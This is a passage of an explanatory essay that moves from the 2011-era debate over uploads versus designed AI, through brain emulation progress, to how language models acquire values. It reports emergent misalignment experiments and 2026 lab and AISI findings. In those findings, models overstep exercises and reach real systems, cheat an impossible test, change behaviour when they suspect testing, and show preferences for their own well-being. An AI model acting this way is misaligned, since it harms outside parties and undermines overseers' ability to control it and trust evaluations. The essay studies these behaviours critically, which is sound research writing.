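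Another argument for uploads in the LessWrong discussion of the 2011 workshop was that they would let cautious teams compete on equal terms. Without uploads, a team building a Friendly AI has to beat teams with an easier task, so it needs far more money or talent than they have. In a race to make the first upload, cautious and careless teams have the same task, and the cautious ones might win by a small margin. The winners would already be so powerful that they would have little reason to rush into AI. Opponents replied that safety researchers were unlikely to outspend everyone else in either race, and that a winner with no good reason to rush might do so out of "natural stupidity".

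An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that designed AI carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe if it comes first. Uploads carry a 10 per cent risk, and the AI that they later build carries 30 per cent, because they do the job better than biological people would. People face the second risk only if they survive the first, so the total is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37.

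If the total risk is 37 per cent, it is clearly better for uploads to come first. But if the uploads were no better than we are at building AI, the risk from the later AI would be 50 per cent and the total would be 55 per cent. With these numbers, uploads reduce the total risk only if they bring the risk from the later AI below about 44 per cent.

So far the example assumes that a team that sets out to make uploads will get them. Suppose instead that pursuing uploads has a 60 per cent chance of producing neuromorphic AI, which carries a 60 per cent risk. The total is then

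0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.37 = 0.508.

That is slightly worse than the 50 per cent risk of letting designed AI come first. The two plans are equally good when the chance of getting neuromorphic AI is about 57 per cent. Raising the estimate from 55 to 60 per cent is therefore enough to change whether someone should support the project or oppose it, and nobody could estimate spillover that accurately.

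The result also depends on the starting estimate of the risk from designed AI. Anyone who accepted the workshop's 14 per cent chance of success would put that risk at 86 per cent. Even if they thought neuromorphic AI was 95 per cent likely to end in catastrophe, and kept the other numbers, they should support uploading unless the chance of spillover was above about 84 per cent. But they would probably also be more pessimistic about uploads and the AI that uploads would build.

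The example leaves out the most common result of an ambitious research programme, in which it makes some progress but another technology reaches the goal first.

### Where brain emulation stands

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review of progress since the 2008 roadmap. They distinguish an emulation, which produces behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain, from a simulation, which need only match the behaviour. A program trained on someone's diary might imitate her style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

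Tools for recording neurons have improved since 2008, when researchers could record the electrical activity of a few hundred neurons at once with electrodes. Now they can record several thousand. They can also follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, though less precisely, by imaging the calcium that enters active cells. But no one has yet recorded every electrical pulse from nearly all the neurons of any animal, even a worm with about 300.

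Mapping the wiring has gone faster. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, partly because AI now does much of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary by MxSchons GmbH, which coordinated the review, projects a cost of about a dollar per neuron by 2030. A human map would then cost tens of billions of dollars.

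By 2025 researchers had complete wiring maps (connectomes) for the worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain, according to the review's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The whole mouse brain is more than 400 times as large. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

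The most striking results of 2026 involve flies. In March the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses, controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. As Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out, the model can't form memories, because nothing in it changes with experience. In September Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which programmers soon had playing video games. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* says it covers more than 166,000 neurons.

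The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied to the excitement, "We have not uploaded flies". Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their strength or speed. The simplest fly models give every neuron the same properties and multiply the number of connections by a single constant, found by trial and error. Such models can still reproduce some simple behaviour, because a fly's wiring determines much of what it does. But many of the game demonstrations relied on extra training. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had practised one song so heavily that it hardly used what it saw and couldn't play others.

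Scientists still lack the rules that Hanson's method needs for each small unit of the brain, especially those for slow changes. According to the 2026 analysis on LessWrong, they understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but not how its connections change over hours and days. Most emulations therefore keep every connection fixed. Such a copy of a person might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not learn anything. The analysis compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person who has taken a drug for a long time. The person would still be recognisable, but their emotions and personality might have changed. This weakens the hope that any upload that works at all will have its original's values.

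Computers, by contrast, are no longer the main obstacle. The analysis estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take between 10,000 and 40,000 of the graphics chips that AI companies use. It cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million such chips by the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. So the critics who said that hardware able to run an upload would produce AI first were right. Recently, AI has also helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI, and few people had worried about help in that direction.

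Some people still want to change the order before AI becomes much more capable. Sandberg co-hosted the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* in Berkeley, on whether developing uploads faster could reduce the danger from AI. Salamon had mentioned in her talk that a partly controlled AI might help people make uploads, who could then build a better AI. According to the 2026 analysis, even this would probably take at least about a year after general AI arrives, because intelligence doesn't remove the physical work. Preparing the tissue alone takes several weeks, and any sensible team would test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain.

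## What did the first capable AI systems turn out to resemble?

The first AI systems that could do a wide range of skilled human work were large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn mostly from a vast amount of text that people wrote for one another, and they are neither uploads nor programs whose goals someone wrote by hand. The closest early prediction was the large neural network that I. J. Good described in 1965, though he expected instructors to teach it like a child.

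### From text to an assistant

The first stage, pre-training, starts with a network whose connections have random strengths. The network receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. The training program adjusts the connections slightly to make the real continuation more likely, and repeats this process over books, news articles, computer code and arguments on web forums. Good predictions require some grasp of the people in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, the network must keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

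Developers call the result a base model. It can continue almost any text in almost any voice. To get an assistant, they format a text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. A second stage, post-training, changes the network until it writes the kind of lines the developers want. Some of this training is meant to give the Assistant a particular character. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes a 2022 method in which developers write a list of principles in plain English, and the model uses it to criticise and revise its own answers. Developers also train the model to solve programming and mathematics problems. It attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever produced the attempts that passed an automatic check.

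The list of principles only helps to produce examples for the network to learn from. The network doesn't run the list as a program, though the list may look like a hand-written goal. The network may learn something other than the principles from these examples, like the one in Yudkowsky's story that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

These systems also have no human original, unlike an upload, which would take its values from one person. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), post-training assembles an assistant's character from fragments of many speakers, so the assistant may value things nobody intended. An uploading team could interview its volunteer, but an assistant draws on too many people for its developers to interview them all.

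### The persona account

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a base model to an author who can write many characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs. Building on earlier writers, they argue that post-training selects one of these characters and refines it. If they are right, the best way to predict what an assistant will do is usually to ask what that character would do.

A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers trained another model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it then said that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Nobody taught the models to say these things, but their answers make sense if a network fills in the rest of a character from a few details.

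In one case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, some words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model was presumably drawing on stories about dangerous AIs, many of which borrow the paperclip example from Bostrom, one of the early writers. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

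Stories about humans can have a similar effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models further on third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, but the characters' traits could still pass to it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found patterns of network activity that correspond to such traits within the first 0.22 per cent of one model's pre-training. Later training changed how the traits showed without erasing the patterns.

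Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that resentment wouldn't appear in an AI by chance. He may well have been right, but a language model can learn about resentment from the human writing it is trained on. His footnote about an AI that gets the idea of hitting back from human literature turned out to describe these systems better than his main argument did. Marks and colleagues recommend treating the Assistant, the character the network portrays, well whether or not it can feel anything. If the network portrays the Assistant as mistreated by humans, it may also portray the Assistant as wanting revenge on its developer.

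AI systems can also learn kindness from human text. But text is a slanted record of human values, since people often describe better behaviour than they manage, and fiction needs villains. Systems trained on it inherit human values much more loosely than supporters of uploading had in mind.

### Is there something behind the character?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't find human-like speech reassuring. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they argue that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and so can't choose what the AIs will want. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Similarly, an AI trained to please its users might come to want something that only went along with pleasing them during training. Once it had enough power, it could pursue that thing in a form that left no room for people.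 Learning to predict what a kind person would say wouldn't make it kind, just as studying drunk people doesn't make an actor drunk. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book as holding that life on Earth will end if the leading companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything.

This is a forecast of indifference, much like Yudkowsky's earlier ones. The comparison with an actor is partly circular, because an actor has a life and wishes of their own before taking the role, and it isn't clear that a base model does. Post-training might create such wishes, though, and much of the present disagreement is about whether it does.

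People who suspect hidden aims often picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the network only runs the character and has no aims of its own. They also describe a case in between. If a company trains an assistant to keep people talking, the network might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although none of its characters cared about it.

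When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without formatting it as a conversation, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. An agent with steady aims of its own would probably not have been so easily sidetracked. A second result is harder to explain. The researchers wrote a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's words. In its continuations, the coin came up heads, for the harmless problem, 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across fifty versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave each side about an even chance.

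The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected lines that weren't the Assistant's. That counts against the strictest operating-system view, but the preference involved was the Assistant's own dislike of poisoning people, not an alien aim. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations are conclusive.

Training for success is a better reason for doubt. Programs that started from random connections have learned to play superhuman chess and Go by trial and error, with no human games to copy, so an AI's aims need not have a human source. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* points out that when developers reward success strongly enough, a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read and less faithful to how it reached its answer. Training that only chose among human characters wouldn't obviously cause that. Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to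 reuse what a network already has. They didn't notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they accept that it might in future.

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book complained mostly about its evidence. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book significantly less coherent than their earlier work and said they didn't fully explain its premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work on AI will destroy the world, objected that the book relies on parables and theory rather than the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Scott Alexander wrote in his *Book Review* that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute offers moral clarity.

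The complaint about evidence is fair, given the book's confident title. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the danger begins only when an AI is powerful enough to win. If so, the behaviour of today's models can't refute their argument when it is good or do much to support it when it is bad.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Few of the early writers would have predicted that training an AI to write insecure code could make it praise the Nazis. Jan Betley and others reported this in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues published a fuller account in *Nature* in 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent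 of the time.

The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second AI scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the remaining answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some of the misaligned answers, the model said that AIs should enslave humans. In another, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who said she had had enough of her husband.

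The researchers ran three controls. One model trained on secure code, and another trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The third trained on the same insecure code as the original model, but in its examples the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three turned out like the original model. The last control is the most informative, because only the apparent motive for writing the code differed. On the persona account, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably malicious in other ways, so the network makes the Assistant malicious in general.

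The headline figure depends on the questions asked and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the original team found a rate of only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate was close to zero in weaker models and about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1. Other teams got rates of up to 40 per cent by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips.

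Later work supports the idea that the villain persona was already in the model. The 2026 follow-up found a small set of activity patterns, present before the extra training, that played a part in training on all four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking these patterns during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) turned single features up or down in four models. This could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and bring misaligned models back almost to normal. The features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, among other things.

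Vetter and colleagues also found that training on human-written documents didn't reliably have this effect, whereas training on instructions and answers made from the same content did. What the Assistant does in the examples may matter more than what the network reads. However, *Story Imprinting* suggests that reading can be enough in some cases, possibly when the characters resemble the Assistant.

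One experiment fits the persona account less well. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a model that was misaligned from training on insecure code write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A reader couldn't infer a villainous character from those numbers, so values can apparently spread between AIs through data that shows no character a person would recognise. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a more mechanical argument to explain the original result, that training makes a model bad in general because that change is easier to find than one limited to a single task.

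These answers express hostility, which most of the early writers had thought unlikely, and the hostility seems to imitate that of human villains. But Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and not directed at any goal, so a model that recommends a hitman in one answer isn't necessarily planning anything. The researchers also warn that their tests may not predict practical harm.

The result also weakens the argument that an upload able to think clearly would have kept its conscience. A language model isn't a brain, but here a modest amount of training changed the model's character while it remained fluent. A small amount of further training on harmless examples greatly reduced the change.

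### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' preferences more generally. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked them to answer "A" or "B" for the one they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing A would cancel out.

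The researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and looked for the numbers that best predicted the choices. In their model, the chance of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. The chance is 50 per cent if the averages are equal, and about 84 per cent if they differ by 1 and each variance is one half.

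Such numbers fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, like those of the traveller in Omohundro's example. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form such circles. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did.

Preferences can be consistent and still strange. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Unlike the indifferent paperclip maker, GPT-4o gave people's lives some weight, but few people would choose these weights.

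Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because the models learn from much of the same text. Minds picked at random from Yudkowsky's map of all possible minds would not be this alike. Agreement doesn't make the models' values good, since they may all have learned the same mistake.

The results are mixed for Omohundro's drives. Larger models were more averse to outcomes in which their own preferences would later reverse, as he would have expected. But with some exceptions, they were also more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, which he would not have expected. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with model size.

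All of this evidence comes from a questionnaire that let models answer only "A" or "B", so they had no direct way to reply that two lives are worth the same. When the researchers allowed free answers to other questions, the largest models chose their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time, so the measured preferences predicted many of their answers but far from all. Mazeika and colleagues also point out that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

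### Laboratory and government assessments in 2026

Developers now publish long reports on the behaviour of each new model. They have an interest in the results, though they also disclose much that is unflattering. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. But in its June 2026 report *Claude Fable 5*, it acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Measurements of the network's activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was overstepping, unlike Yudkowsky's traffic controller, which had no idea that it was doing anything wrong.

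Some of this behaviour reached the outside world. In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported on security exercises in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In an earlier case, the institute accidentally set a model an impossible test, and the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert.

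Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real companies or organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error made this false. A search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

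These incidents look more like what theorists expected from indifferent machines than like a rebellion, since the models harmed other people's systems while trying to complete a task. But they are poor evidence of complete indifference, because a model that believes it is in a game has less reason to hold back.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic still judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. But by September it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

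Another problem with testing is that models often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one new model in November. Auditors with access to the network's internal activity judged that in 43 per cent of test conversations, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. These numbers come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

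Suppose an audit of 1,000 conversations finds serious misconduct in two. If the model behaved well in 430 of the others only because it suspected a test, those 430 are no evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. The rate among the remaining 570 is about 0.35 per cent instead of 0.2. This correction is fairly small, but it assumes that the auditors spotted every case of suspicion and that the remaining conversations resemble the situations that matter most. Nobody can stage a convincing opportunity to take over the world, and a model able to use a real one might be the least likely to be fooled by a staged one.

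### Expectations about minds that nobody could stop

Language models are a good test of some old claims about where an AI's values come from. They show that an AI can acquire human motives, good and bad, without anyone programming or evolving them. An AI can also have the concept of wrongdoing and still do wrong, which was Yudkowsky's main point against Hibbard. Companies produced fairly well-behaved assistants without first spending decades on a separate science of Friendliness. That doesn't make them Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires an AI to behave well however capable it becomes.

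The evidence is less clear on whether intelligence makes a mind good. In one experiment, more capable models showed a stronger aversion to coercive power, but in another, more capable models were more likely to behave maliciously after training on insecure code. Both experiments mainly used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since surpassed.

Other expectations concern an AI that could redesign itself many times, or that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Developers can retrain or switch off the models they test, so the results are weak evidence about an AI that they couldn't retrain or switch off.

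*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for a superintelligence. No superintelligence wrote any of the training data, so the network has no superintelligent character to select. Developers would have to build the extra intelligence by rewarding success at tasks like programming and mathematics. The author doubts that this training would change a character's values the way learning and reflection would change a good person's.

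One commenter on the essay objected that fiction already includes kind superintelligences, such as those in Iain Banks's Culture novels. The author answered that humans wrote those characters' lines, so a model that learned from them would only be imitating a human's idea of a superintelligence. Another commenter thought a model's trained traits would mostly persist, because it would never suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. On this view, the danger is a bad trait that the model already has but doesn't show until it is powerful. A third observed that people who enhanced their own minds would have no kind, superintelligent human to imitate either. The same would be true of an upload.
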